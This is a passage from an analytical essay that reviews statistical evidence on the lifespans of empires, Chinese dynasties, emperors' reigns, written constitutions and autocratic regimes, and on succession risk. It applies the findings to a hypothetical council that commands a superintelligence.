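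An exponential curve passes the ordinary test on the 41 durations in Arbesman's list, with a p-value of about 0.08, but fails the corrected test, with a p-value of about 0.01. The list rounds most durations to the nearest decade. Allowing for that raises the corrected p-value to about 0.03, and the curve still fails. The next table shows where the curve fits poorly. An empire-year is one year in the life of one empire.

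| Age of empire | Endings | Empire-years observed | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 years | 2 | 2,030 | 0.1% |
| 51 to 100 years | 16 | 1,670 | 1.0% |
| 101 to 200 years | 8 | 2,010 | 0.4% |
| Over 200 years | 15 | 3,120 | 0.5% |

An exponential curve with the same mean predicts eight or nine endings in the first 50 years, but the list has two. After the first century the risk is nearly flat, as in Arbesman's model. The list therefore gives little support for a constant risk from the start. It does not match the pattern Scheffer and colleagues describe either, since the risk peaks between 51 and 100 years instead of climbing for two centuries. The low risk in the first 50 years may also come from how the list dates empires. An empire had to reach "adulthood" to be listed, so those that fell apart while still growing are missing.

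Ciliberti's larger sample is better evidence on this point because it includes several empires that lasted only a few years, but 168 cases are enough to detect only a strong ageing effect. The ordinary test rejects the exponential curve when the largest gap between the curve and the data exceeds about 10 percentage points, or about 8 with the correction. If the yearly risk doubled over two centuries, the gap would be about 7 points, which the test would often miss. A fivefold rise would produce a gap of about 12 points, which the test would probably detect. Ciliberti's result therefore counts against a steep rise in risk among these 168 empires, but a mild rise remains quite possible.

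Mixed samples can also hide ageing. Ciliberti's data combine Bronze Age kingdoms, colonial empires and the Third Reich, and some of these were surely much more fragile than others from the start. The early loss of the fragile ones would lower the average risk among those that remained. If each empire also became more fragile with age, the two effects could roughly cancel, and the risk would look roughly constant. Ciliberti's paper came out two years after the one by Scheffer and colleagues but discusses neither that paper nor this possibility.

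### Whether missing states could explain the rise

The finding that risk rises with age could be false, reflecting only a shortage of short-lived states in the record.

Suppose that every state faces a constant 0.5% risk of collapse each year, but that short-lived states are less likely to appear in the dataset. Say a state that collapsed almost at once has a 39% chance of appearing, and this chance rises steadily with lifespan, reaching 100% at 200 years. The recorded states will show a yearly risk that starts at 0.25%, doubles over two centuries and then stays level, as Scheffer and colleagues found. Only 22% of all states need to be missing to produce this pattern. To produce a false fivefold rise, the shortest-lived states would need a 14% chance of appearing, and 32% of all states would be missing.

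Those shares are not implausible for a record that begins in 2000 BCE. MOROS's entry rules could add to the effect, since a conqueror's realm that broke up after 15 years might fail several of them. But the explanation also requires many states that lasted a century to be missing from the dataset. In the first version of the calculation, nearly a third of all such states would be missing. That may be believable for the ancient steppe but is much less so for Europe in 1600.

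Kemp's list omits states that nobody recorded, and none of the checks he describes in the BBC article would reveal this. Neither removing the dynasties nor trying earlier and later dates for the listed states would add the missing ones. The article's two main caveats are that states end in different ways and that their dates are disputed. It does not mention unrecorded states.

The agreement between the two databases is also weaker support than it appears, because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS and the samples overlap. Both also depend on the same historians and archaeologists, so brief states missing from one are probably missing from the other.

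The similar pattern in China is a better reply. Chinese historians wrote official histories of past dynasties, including some very short ones, and the MOROS team added entries from specialist sources on China. *Goliath's Curse* cites the Later Han, which ruled for four years, as an example of a fleeting state. If lost records entirely explained the rise in risk, the rise should be weak or absent where records are good. A stronger test would compare the size of the rise in well-documented and poorly documented regions and periods.

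So few states reach high ages that leaving out two or three can change the measured risk at those ages. The 30 cases that Kemp left out of MOROS include Elam, which is the longest-lived empire in Arbesman's list and one of the two longest-lived in Ciliberti's, and Venice, another of Ciliberti's five longest-lived cases. Leaving out such states raises the measured risk at high ages and so makes the contrast with young states look larger.

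On balance, the evidence suggests that risk rises somewhat after the early decades, because the increase appears in both of the larger samples and in several regions, but its size is much less certain. A planner could reasonably assume that a new institution is somewhat safer in its first century than later, but should not assume that the risk falls after that.

### Proposed causes of ageing

Scheffer and colleagues suggest four reasons why states might weaken with age: environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and extractive institutions, which take wealth from most people for the benefit of a few. All four can build up slowly, as when farmland loses its fertility over generations or a few families accumulate land and public offices. Kemp adds competition between elites, and the spread of disease and conflict as cities become more crowded.

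The lifespan data cannot be used to test any of these ideas because they record only when each state began and ended, not its soil, wealth or number of officials. To test whether inequality causes states to end, researchers would have to measure it at several points in each state's life and check whether the risk of ending follows inequality more closely than it follows age. Scheffer and colleagues present their result as a reason to look for mechanisms that work over about 200 years. CSER plans to add the main proposed causes of each state's end to MOROS, which would be a first step towards such tests.

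Some evidence from other data suggests that societies lose resilience before a collapse. Many complex systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a sudden change, which researchers call critical slowing down. Kemp reports signs of it among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States. Shortly before a collapse, both populations took longer to recover from shocks such as drought. The Pueblo crises came in around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, an average of 195 years apart. This is close to the two centuries in the study of states, but it is based on only three intervals, which range from 140 to 255 years. Resource notes that data of this kind do not exist for most premodern states, and that the examples are not irrefutable evidence.

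The argument from complexity has received the most mathematical attention. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists, and that each addition brings a smaller benefit until the costs outweigh the gains. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turned this into an equation for an empire's territory:

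dx/dt = r·x·(1 - exp(αt))

Here x is the empire's area as a share of its peak, t is the number of years since the peak (negative before it), r is the natural rate of expansion and α is the rate at which the burden of administration grows. Before the peak, the term in brackets is positive and the empire expands. At the peak the term is zero. Afterwards it is negative, and the empire loses a growing share of its remaining area each year.

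The equation closely fits the territory of 14 empires, from the Delhi Sultanate to Napoleonic France. For Britain, the fitted value of α is about 7% per year. As an independent check, Roman and colleagues compare this with the growth of the Colonial Service, the officials who ran the overseas empire. It grew from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, which they estimate as 5–7% per year.

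This is weak evidence that complexity caused the decline. The equation makes decline inevitable for any positive α, and all 14 empires in the sample did decline, so a good fit was likely whatever the cause. The measure of the burden also changes from case to case, with the number of officials used for Britain, government spending for Qing China and the square root of economic output for Nazi Germany. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some abrupt losses that they considered quirks of the records, such as the 90% of its area that the Portuguese Empire lost between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil became independent in 1822, so at least that loss was real and sudden. The model describes territory, so it gives no hazard rate to compare with the lifespan studies.

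*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* offers a more specific explanation of the 200-year timescale. It simulates agrarian states in Europe, Asia and Africa. In the simulation, a state collapses when its elite has grown too large for the positions available. The first states on a thinly populated plain take around 500 years to reach that point. Their successors take about 200, because they start with larger populations. About 30% of the simulated states end this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have no rivals strong enough to conquer them, and all of them collapse from within. These results show that crowding among the elite could produce lifespans of about two centuries, but they are not proof that real states collapsed for this reason, because the mechanism is built into the model.

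Researchers also disagree about how much of the danger to a state comes from inside it. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on Scheffer's team, argues in the press release that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. Ciliberti thinks that when a large empire collapses, the more likely cause is a rare outside shock, such as a massive invasion or a major climate crisis. This matters for the plan because a superintelligence might be able to repel invaders and manage droughts without being able to stop its commanders from fighting one another. But Ciliberti's view rests mainly on a model of how empires grow, and the lifespan data cannot settle the question because start and end dates don't show whether a state decayed from within or lost a war.

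## How long dynasties and individual rulers have lasted

Unlike the lifespan data for states, records of individual rulers often include how each reign ended. In *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, Wang collected these details for the 282 emperors who ruled in China between 221 BCE and 1911. Just over half died naturally. Members of the political elite murdered, overthrew or forced out 27%, and another 11% fell in civil wars. Foreign wars ended only seven reigns, so a superintelligence that could repel any invader would remove one of the smallest of these risks.

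A family can keep the throne through many reigns. Wang counts 49 Chinese dynasties, which lasted 70 years on average. The average dynasty had about six emperors, who reigned for about 12 years each.

### The reigns of emperors

Chinese emperors seem to have faced the same risk of losing the throne in every year of their reigns. Haywood reported this in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, based on work with fellow statisticians Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg on emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. The half-life of a reign was 10 years, which means a risk of about 7% per year. At that rate, one emperor in eight would still be on the throne after 30 years.

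This is surprising, because people become more likely to die as they get older. An emperor who took the throne at 10 should usually reign longer than one who took it at 60, but Haywood found that the length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age at the start. *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (Nikitin, 2018) summarises the team's explanation. A ruler faces many threats but also has strong protection, so only an exceptional threat ends a reign. If exceptional threats arrive rarely and at random, the time until the first one follows an exponential distribution.

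*Brittle power* (2007), an earlier paper by the same team (Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood), reported a constant hazard for Roman emperors, but that result is weaker than the Chinese one. Nikitin applied a range of other statistical tests to the 53 reigns from Nerva to Theodosius (96 to 395 CE), and they gave mixed results on whether the hazard was constant. For all 76 emperors up to the fall of the western empire in 476, five of seven tests rejected a constant hazard. Nikitin suspects that the test Khmaladze's team used is not sensitive enough. The team used the same kind of test on the Chinese reigns, but the larger sample of 161 emperors made a real departure from a constant hazard easier to detect.

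Other researchers have studied only the violent deaths of Roman emperors. Saleh's 2019 study covered 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, 43 of whom died by murder, by suicide or in battle. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed Saleh's data and added the eastern emperors up to 1453, for a total of 175. Both studies treat a natural death as censoring, because it leaves unknown how long the emperor would otherwise have avoided a violent death.

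Saleh fitted the data with a mixture of two Weibull curves. The larger one has 88% of the weight and a shape k of 0.62, so the risk of violent death is highest at the start of a reign and then falls. The smaller one adds a cluster of violent deaths at around 15 years. Ramos and colleagues instead fitted a curve in which the yearly risk falls until year 13, jumps about twentyfold and then falls again. They also allowed for emperors who would never have died violently however long they ruled, and estimated their share at 25%.

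The danger in the early years is better established than the later jump. Saleh's smaller curve corresponds to only eight or nine emperors, and when Ramos and colleagues analysed all 175, their best fit had four change points instead of one. A curve with that many change points can easily fit chance variation in the data.

An emperor's risk of violent death can fall while the overall risk stays constant. An emperor who survives the first few years has probably dealt with the most dangerous rivals but is also getting older, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. If so, the risk of violent death is highest at the start of a reign, and each change of ruler returns it to that level.

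### The lifespans of Chinese dynasties

Most Chinese dynasties lost the throne within a few generations. *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) lists 31 major dynasties, which lasted from 3 years (the Later Han) to 295 years (the Qing), with a mean of 98 and a median of 55. Wang's average is lower because his longer list includes more brief dynasties, such as the Heng Chu (403–404), which lasted less than a year.

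The table below gives the yearly risk of ending at different ages in the list of 31.

| Age of dynasty | Endings | Dynasty-years observed | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 years | 18 | 1,321 | 1.4% |
| 61 to 100 years | 0 | 520 | 0% |
| 101 to 200 years | 8 | 886 | 0.9% |
| Over 200 years | 5 | 300 | 1.7% |

Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from lists like this one. Chen and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution to the durations of 31 Chinese dynasties and estimated a shape parameter k of 0.999. A k of 1 means that a dynasty's risk of ending stays the same as it ages, and a higher k means that the risk rises. They nevertheless suggest a "Weibull aging process", which their Chinese estimate does not support. With so few dynasties, the true k could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 1.3. Their estimate for 28 Egyptian dynasties is 1.42, so the risk there probably did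 rise with age.

Lam, Bellavia and colleagues (2010) concluded the opposite in *Bilinear Effect in Complex Systems*, that Chinese dynasties became safer as they aged. They plotted the dynasties' lifespans in rank order and found that the points lie close to two straight lines, which meet at 57 years. Below that age, each dynasty outlasts the next in the ranking by 3.6 years on average, and above it by 22.2 years. They infer that a dynasty older than 57 years was much less likely to fall, perhaps because it had learned to adapt.

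Their graph is weak evidence for this, because lifespans with a constant hazard also form a curve that is shallow among the short lives and steep among the long ones, and two straight lines can approximate it quite well. The list of 31 has no endings between ages 59 and 103, but if the hazard were constant, about 6% of samples this size would contain a gap at least as striking somewhere. The risk was also highest after age 200, which does not suggest lasting safety.

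The power law that an earlier study reported for 22 Chinese dynasties also implies that risk falls as a dynasty ages. Overall, a constant risk of about 1% per year fits the 31 dynasties as well as more complicated models do. These dynasties do not show the steady two-century rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found for states. This weakens the argument that good Chinese records confirm their result, although a mild rise could easily go undetected in 31 cases.

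In Washington State University's press release on that study, Chi Xu calls the ceiling of around 300 years "middle-school textbook knowledge in China" and says there are many explanations but no consensus. Chance is one possible explanation. If 31 dynasties face a constant risk of ending each year and last 98 years on average, there is a 23% chance that none reaches 300 years. For 49 dynasties with Wang's average of 70 years, the chance is 51%.

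The upper limit on dynasty length also depends on how historians divide the dynasties. Chen and colleagues list the Northern Song (167 years) and the Southern Song (152 years) separately, but one family ruled through both, for a total of 319 years. The Han family held the throne for about four centuries, interrupted by the usurper Wang Mang. These totals would be the relevant ones if a family commanded the superintelligence.

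The North African historian Ibn Khaldun estimated in the fourteenth century that a dynasty usually lasts three generations of 40 years, or 120 years. In his account, founders win power through their group's strong solidarity, their children grow used to comfort, and by the third generation the solidarity is gone.

Ibn Khaldun's figure is close to the Chinese averages, but only three of the 31 dynasties lasted between 100 and 140 years. A regular three-generation cycle should have produced many more. Ten lasted longer than 120 years, about as many as we would expect if the risk of collapse stayed constant over a dynasty's life. The Chinese list is only an indirect test of his theory, however, because he drew mainly on Arab and Berber dynasties, whose founders often came from tribes outside the cities they conquered.

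### Why successions are dangerous

Dynasties often lose the throne during a succession. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), a monarch's death in Europe between 1000 and 1800 began a period of instability, often with civil or foreign war, that lasted until a new monarch was secure. Foreign rivals could take advantage, and Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, give the example of the Inca Empire, where two brothers were fighting over the throne when Pizarro invaded in 1531.

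Kokkonen and Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014) distinguishes two problems of succession. One, the coordination problem, starts while the old ruler is still alive. A ruler stays in power by rewarding the elite (nobles, generals and officials) for their loyalty. If there is no agreed heir, the elite expect a struggle when the ruler dies and cannot count on being rewarded afterwards. As the ruler ages, they have less reason to stay loyal and more reason to seize power before someone else does.

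Naming an heir solves it but creates the crown-prince problem. The heir gains a motive to remove the ruler and, as the second most important person in the country, often the means. An heir close to the ruler's age has a particularly strong motive, because waiting for the ruler to die naturally might leave little or no time to rule.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, reduces both problems. Everyone knows who the next ruler will be, so the elite can expect the regime to continue and to keep rewarding them. The son is a generation younger than his father, so he can usually expect a long reign if he waits to inherit.

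### Primogeniture and election in Europe

To test Tullock's argument, Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, usually by nobles choosing from within a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, under which a ruler's brothers inherit before his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They treated reigns that ended in other ways, such as by natural death, as censored.

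| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Kokkonen and Sundell then used a Cox model, which compares risk between groups without assuming how that risk changes over a reign. After controlling for the historical period, they found that the risk of deposition was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was 63% lower when they also controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

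The risk was still 66% lower under primogeniture when Kokkonen and Sundell compared monarchs only with others in the same state, which was possible because twelve of the states changed their succession rule during the period. This rules out permanent differences between countries as the explanation, such as kings always having been more secure in the states that adopted primogeniture. But a king might have changed the rule when his position was already improving, in which case the rule itself might have done little.

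Their coding also makes successions look somewhat safer than they were, because it leaves out succession laws that failed immediately. They count a law only if at least one heir inherited under it and kept the throne for a year. They apply the same requirement to all three systems, so it probably distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts the estimated level of risk.

The evidence that an heir close to the monarch's own age is dangerous is less direct. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. But cause and effect could run the other way, because a king who lost the throne young often had no adult son to follow him. In a separate analysis of 27 European monarchies, Krishnarajan, Moller and Sundell found that siblings, as well as children, helped protect a monarch against challengers, so a brother may be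 dangerous mainly when he is next in line.

The result was similar in China, where emperors usually had many sons and could choose an heir from among them. Wang found that emperors who named a successor were 64% less likely to lose the throne to rivals. Timing may explain some of this difference, because an emperor whom rivals overthrew in his first year had little chance to name anyone.

The obvious drawback of primogeniture is that it selects rulers by birth and not by ability. Election and brother succession usually produced adults who could lead an army. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies removed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other monarchies, but the pattern later reversed. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that internal stability eventually made the states with primogeniture stronger.

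Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout the period, ten survived to its end and only one, Mallorca, was conquered. All 11 states that kept to election or agnatic seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, and location could also explain the difference, since six of those nine conquered states, including Serbia and the Byzantine Empire, lay in the path of Ottoman expansion.

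Elected rulers also tended to be older when they took office. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* (Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues, 2023) covers 59 popes and 67 doges, the elected heads of the Venetian republic, from the mid-fourteenth century onwards. The popes took office at a median age of 64 and the doges at 70, compared with 27 for other rulers in southern Europe. The median reign was 9 years for the popes and 6 years for the doges, compared with 27 years for the other rulers, although the 27-year figure excludes rulers who died before the age of 40.

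Venice nevertheless got through 66 changes of doge in this period before the republic fell in 1797. If each change had carried a 10% risk of collapse, its chance of surviving all 66 would have been about 1 in 1,000. Venice is famous partly because it lasted, but this record still suggests that its elections were much safer than those of most elective monarchies.

One likely reason is that the doge shared power with several councils, which carried on when he died. Kokkonen and Sundell compare an autocracy to an arch with the ruler as its keystone, and a modern democracy to a web of institutions that holds together when one of them changes its leader. A commanding council that replaced its members one at a time would be more like the web. But if one member gave the orders in practice, that member's death could still set off a struggle.

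### The odds over fifteen successions

Even a modest risk at each succession becomes large over several centuries. Suppose a dynasty has a new ruler every 20 years and a 10% chance of losing the throne at each succession. It faces 15 successions in 300 years, and its chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^15, or about 21%. Its chance of survival drops below half at the seventh succession, after about 140 years.

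The 10% is an assumption, and the historical risk may have been higher. Wang's 49 Chinese dynasties had 282 emperors, so about 17% of reigns were the last of their dynasty. The European figure of 16% deposed under primogeniture is not directly comparable, because a relative could replace a deposed king and keep the dynasty going, and a family could also lose the throne to a foreign conqueror or for lack of heirs.

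| Risk at each succession | A new ruler every 20 years (15 successions) | A new ruler every 10 years (30 successions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 74% |
| 5% | 46% | 21% |
| 10% | 21% | 4% |
| 17% | 6% | 0.4% |

These chances of lasting 300 years assume that every dynasty faces the same risk. If half of all dynasties had a 2% risk at each succession and the other half 18%, the average risk at the first succession would still be 10%, but 39% of the dynasties would last through all 15 successions.

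For a dynasty to have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years with a new ruler every 20 years, the risk at each succession would have to be about 0.7%. Having fewer successions also helps. If each ruler stayed for 40 years, perhaps because people lived longer, the dynasty would face only seven successions before its 300th year, and a 10% risk at each would give it a 48% chance of surviving them all.

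## How long constitutions and modern regimes have lasted

A council in command of a superintelligence would need a charter that sets out who sits on it, how it replaces its members and what it may order. National constitutions are the most similar documents that exist in large numbers, and about half of them have lasted less than 20 years.

### The survival of written constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutional systems in independent countries between 1789 and 2006. By 2006, other constitutions had replaced 518 of them, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

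Half of constitutions end within 18 years, and only 19% are still in force after 50 years. About 7% last less than two years. These figures come from a Kaplan–Meier curve, which accounts for constitutions still in force in 2006.

Constitutions have lasted longest in Western Europe, where the average is 32 years. The average is 19 years in Asia, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country.

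In this dataset, a constitution ends when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it. Changes made through the constitution's own amendment procedure do not end it, however large they are. The US Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its drafters ignored the procedure for amending the Articles.

Regimes often outlast their constitutions. About half of all new constitutions take effect within three years of a change of regime, but the Dominican Republic stayed authoritarian through almost all of its 29 constitutions. A constitution can also outlast a regime. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the country's return to democracy, though with large amendments. The members of a commanding council could therefore stay in power after losing their charter, or a different group could take control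 under the same charter.

### Figures that disagree

In an early draft with the same title, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) gave much shorter lifespans, with a median of 8 years and a mean of 14.9 years for 736 constitutions. These figures do not correct for censoring. They seem to include constitutions still in force at their current ages, because the North American mean is 39 years and the median is 8, a gap that would be hard to explain without the US Constitution. The underestimate is probably large, because half of the constitutional events in the draft's data date from 1961 or later.

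The 2007 paper's mean of 17 years probably has the same fault, although Elkins and colleagues write that they accounted for censoring. If half of constitutions last at least 18 years and 19% last at least 50, the mean should be about 30 years. The regional averages are close to those in the draft, so they are probably too low as well. The error is probably largest for Africa, where half of the constitutional events date from 1979 or later and few constitutions could have lasted long by the time of the study.

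A third discrepancy concerns the yearly risk. The team's book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the half-life at 19 years. But a passage from the book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives a yearly risk that peaks at 27 in 1,000, at age 15. If the risk never exceeded that, the half-life would be at least 26 years. A half-life of 19 years requires an average yearly risk of about 37 in 1,000 over those years. Smoothing a curve can flatten its peak, but it should not lower the average this much.

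The half-life is more credible than the peak. The 2007 regression sample contains 571 endings in 12,454 country-years, or about 46 per 1,000 country-years. At a constant rate, that implies a half-life of 15 years. A planner could reasonably use 15 to 19 years and disregard the figure of 27 per 1,000.

The team's estimates of how risk changes with age also vary between versions. In the 2006 draft, the risk peaks when constitutions are in their early forties and again at about 140 years. In the 2007 paper it peaks at about 10 and 35, and in the book only at 15. The individual peaks probably mean little, since they move so much when the data are nearly the same.

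The evidence better supports a mild decline in risk with age. The 2007 survival curve implies an average risk of about 3.9% per year up to age 18 and 3.0% from then until age 50. Scheffer and colleagues found the opposite pattern for states. The decline could mean that constitutions gain authority as they age, or only that the weakest ones end first.

Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100 in a 2014 count by Ginsburg and Melton, reported in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival*. That is less than 2%, but most of the 900 had been written less than a century earlier. Only about a quarter of the constitutional events in the 2006 draft date from before 1923. If the same was true of the 900, at most about 225 were old enough, and roughly 6% of those reached 100. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 18 years, 2% would reach that age.

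### Why executives break constitutions

Elkins and colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to a decision by the executive, the person who heads the government. In their model, a war, an economic crisis or some other shock often makes the constitution's limits more burdensome to obey, and the executive decides whether to exceed them. The executive can do so by changing the limits through an amendment or a favourable court ruling, or by replacing or suspending the constitution, which ends it. The people who could enforce the constitution then either punish the executive or give way.

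An executive who expects punishment is more likely to respect constitutional limits, or at least to change them legally. But no outside authority enforces a constitution the way a court enforces a contract. Citizens and elites have to enforce it together, and anyone who confronts the executive alone is likely to fail and suffer for it. A written constitution helps by defining violations in advance, so people can expect others to object to the same acts.

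When a constitution limits presidential terms, a president may replace the constitution or get it amended, or the limit may hold. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and introduced a new one. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia instead obtained amendments that let them run again, and the constitutions survived. Mexico's 1917 constitution allows a president only one term, and no president had successfully broken that limit by the time of the study.

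This model suggests that the plan is vulnerable to a council member gaining sole control of an obedient superintelligence. An ordinary executive needs soldiers and officials to carry out an illegal order, and some of them may refuse. The council member would need far fewer people to cooperate.

### Design features that affect survival

Elkins and colleagues tested the model with a Weibull regression, which estimates how much each factor changes a constitution's risk of ending when the other factors stay the same. Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

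They estimated how often each set of amendment rules, such as the size of the majority required and the number of bodies that must agree, would produce a change under average conditions. Counting amendments alone would not have worked, because a political crisis can lead a country both to amend its constitution and to replace it.

The table below gives some of the other estimates.

| Factor | Estimated change in the risk of ending |
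|---|---|
| A court can review laws against the constitution | 43% lower |
| Coup in the same year or the previous two | 121% higher |
| Defeat in war | 52% higher |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country within five years | 12% higher |
| Years since 1945, compared with those before 1919 | 72% higher |

The estimate for court review is less reliable than it looks. In the 2006 draft, Elkins and colleagues found that review nearly tripled the risk, but they suspected that the recent popularity of courts with this power had distorted the result. After they changed the model and enlarged the sample, review appeared to lower the risk instead. Easy amendment appeared to lower the risk in both versions, although the draft measured ease of amendment by counting actual amendments.

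Easy amendment makes a constitution last longer partly by letting later leaders change what it says, which may defeat its founders' purpose. If a government rewrites half of its constitution by amendment, the constitution counts as surviving, but making the same changes without following the amendment procedure counts as ending it.

The evidence that inclusive drafting helps constitutions last is weaker. Elkins and colleagues had no direct record of who took part, so they used substitutes such as whether a referendum or an elected convention approved the constitution. Such approval seemed to lengthen a constitution's life in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may be only for show. Even in democracies, the result was significant only at the 10% level. Constitutions written while a country was becoming more democratic lasted slightly longer. Those written under foreign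 occupation did not end sooner than others.

In the 2007 results, longer constitutions lasted somewhat longer. Elkins and colleagues had expected the opposite, because each specific rule gives an executive another reason to break the constitution. The added detail may have helped because groups that had won specific promises had more reason to defend the document.

Ginsburg and Melton later applied the same three ideas to Norway, whose constitution dates from 1814. According to The Local, they credit its survival mainly to flexibility. A proposed amendment must wait until after the next general election and then win two-thirds of the votes in parliament. This process is slow but easier than in most countries, and Norway had made 316 amendments by 2014. Norway's foreign ministry wholly funded the programme that published their paper, so the praise is not fully independent.

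The US Constitution, the oldest constitution, does not fit the pattern. It is short and very hard to amend, and a small group drafted it in defiance of their instructions. A charter with all the recommended features would have better odds of lasting, but the study cannot be used to predict how long any single charter will last.

It is not always desirable for a constitution to last long. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he estimated that most of the adults alive at its adoption would have died by then. If it lasted longer, he thought, one generation would be governing the next. Elkins and colleagues reply that citizens need time to learn a constitution's rules before they can defend them. Jefferson's objection would be stronger against a charter meant to last for centuries.

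### How often autocratic regimes fail

Autocratic regimes have failed about as often as constitutions. Of the 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues recorded for 1946 to 2010, 54 were still in power at the end. The other 226 ended over 4,587 country-years, a rate of 4.9% per year. If that rate is constant, the half-life is 14 years. This matches the median Geddes and colleagues report and is twice the average time before a dictator is ousted.

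The average combines regime types with very different failure rates. Monarchies failed at about 2% per year, which implies a half-life of 34 years. Military regimes, in which a group of officers rules and can restrain its leader, failed at about 13% per year, a half-life of 5 years. The rate for monarchies is based on only 12 endings, so the true figure could be from about 1% to 3.5%.

*Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types* (Kailitz and Stockemer, 2017) estimates failure rates for more types of regime, using data from 1946 to 2009 and a different classification that separates communist regimes from other one-party states. The published rates are for a typical country in the 1990s, when regimes fell unusually often. The paper's estimate of the difference between decades implies rates about half as high for the 2000s, close to the figures from Geddes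 and colleagues.

| Type of regime | Geddes and colleagues, 1946–2010 | Kailitz and Stockemer, 1990s | The same model, adjusted to the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | about 2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Communist | – | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Other one-party | – | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| Personalist | – | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| Electoral autocracy | – | 16.2% | 8.5% |
| Military | about 13% | 26.7% | 15% |

In a personalist regime, one ruler has almost unlimited authority. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but the elections are unfair or the winner faces few limits. The personalist rate of about 7% is also consistent with data from Geddes and colleagues, in which military and personalist regimes together have a median life of 8 years. That median implies that about 8% of them end each year, so if the military rate is 13%, the personalist rate should be below 8%.

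Some of these estimates depend heavily on the model. When Kailitz and Stockemer also controlled for repression and for whether the country had a legislature, the military rate fell from 26.7% to 4.1% and the personalist rate from 13.9% to 2.7%. The rates probably fell because few such regimes have an elected legislature, so the second model estimates the rate for a kind of military regime that hardly exists. Monarchies and communist regimes had the lowest rates in both models.

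Kailitz and Stockemer think that monarchies and communist regimes last because their elites' positions depend on the regime. Aristocrats would lose their inherited privileges if the monarchy fell, and communist officials would lose careers that depend on the party. Both groups therefore have reason to defend the regime even if they dislike the ruler or no longer believe the ideology. Officers who run a military regime, however, can return to their barracks and remain officers. Some military regimes, such as those in Turkey, ended because the officers kept a promise to hand back power.

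This account disputes Geddes's earlier argument that ruling parties of any kind stabilise autocracies because rival factions do better by staying together. In the table, one-party regimes without a communist ideology fail about as often as personalist ones. Grouping all dominant-party regimes together may therefore make the non-communist ones look more durable than they are, because the communist ones raise the average.

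If Kailitz and Stockemer are right, a commanding council would last longer if its members stood to lose everything when it fell. But those members would then also have a reason to keep control after the council had stopped serving its purpose.

Democracies seem less likely to break down than any of these autocracies. The Historical Regimes Data of Djuve and colleagues covers both kinds of regime and does not count an ordinary election defeat as an ending. They measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main model implies that the odds of a regime scoring 0.9 breaking down in a given year are about one-eighth of those for a regime scoring 0 with the same income and growth rate. The odds are highest at a score of about 0.3, where they are roughly twice those at 0.

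A council answerable to voters might therefore do better than the autocratic rates suggest. But a country with regular elections also has courts, parties and a press that can resist a leader who tries to stay in power. A council could hold elections without having any of these.

### Waves of breakdown

Djuve and colleagues found that regime breakdowns came in two long waves, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer period. The first wave includes the Napoleonic Wars, the revolutions of 1848 and many coups in Latin America. The second includes both world wars, decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. They located the turning points with a statistical model for detecting lasting shifts in the yearly average, and four shifts fitted the data best.

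Breakdown rates differ even more between individual years. About 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, and almost as many did in the years just after each world war. From 1880 to the First World War, between 1% and 5% broke down each year. One year with a 20% risk reduces a regime's chance of survival about as much as seven years at 3%.

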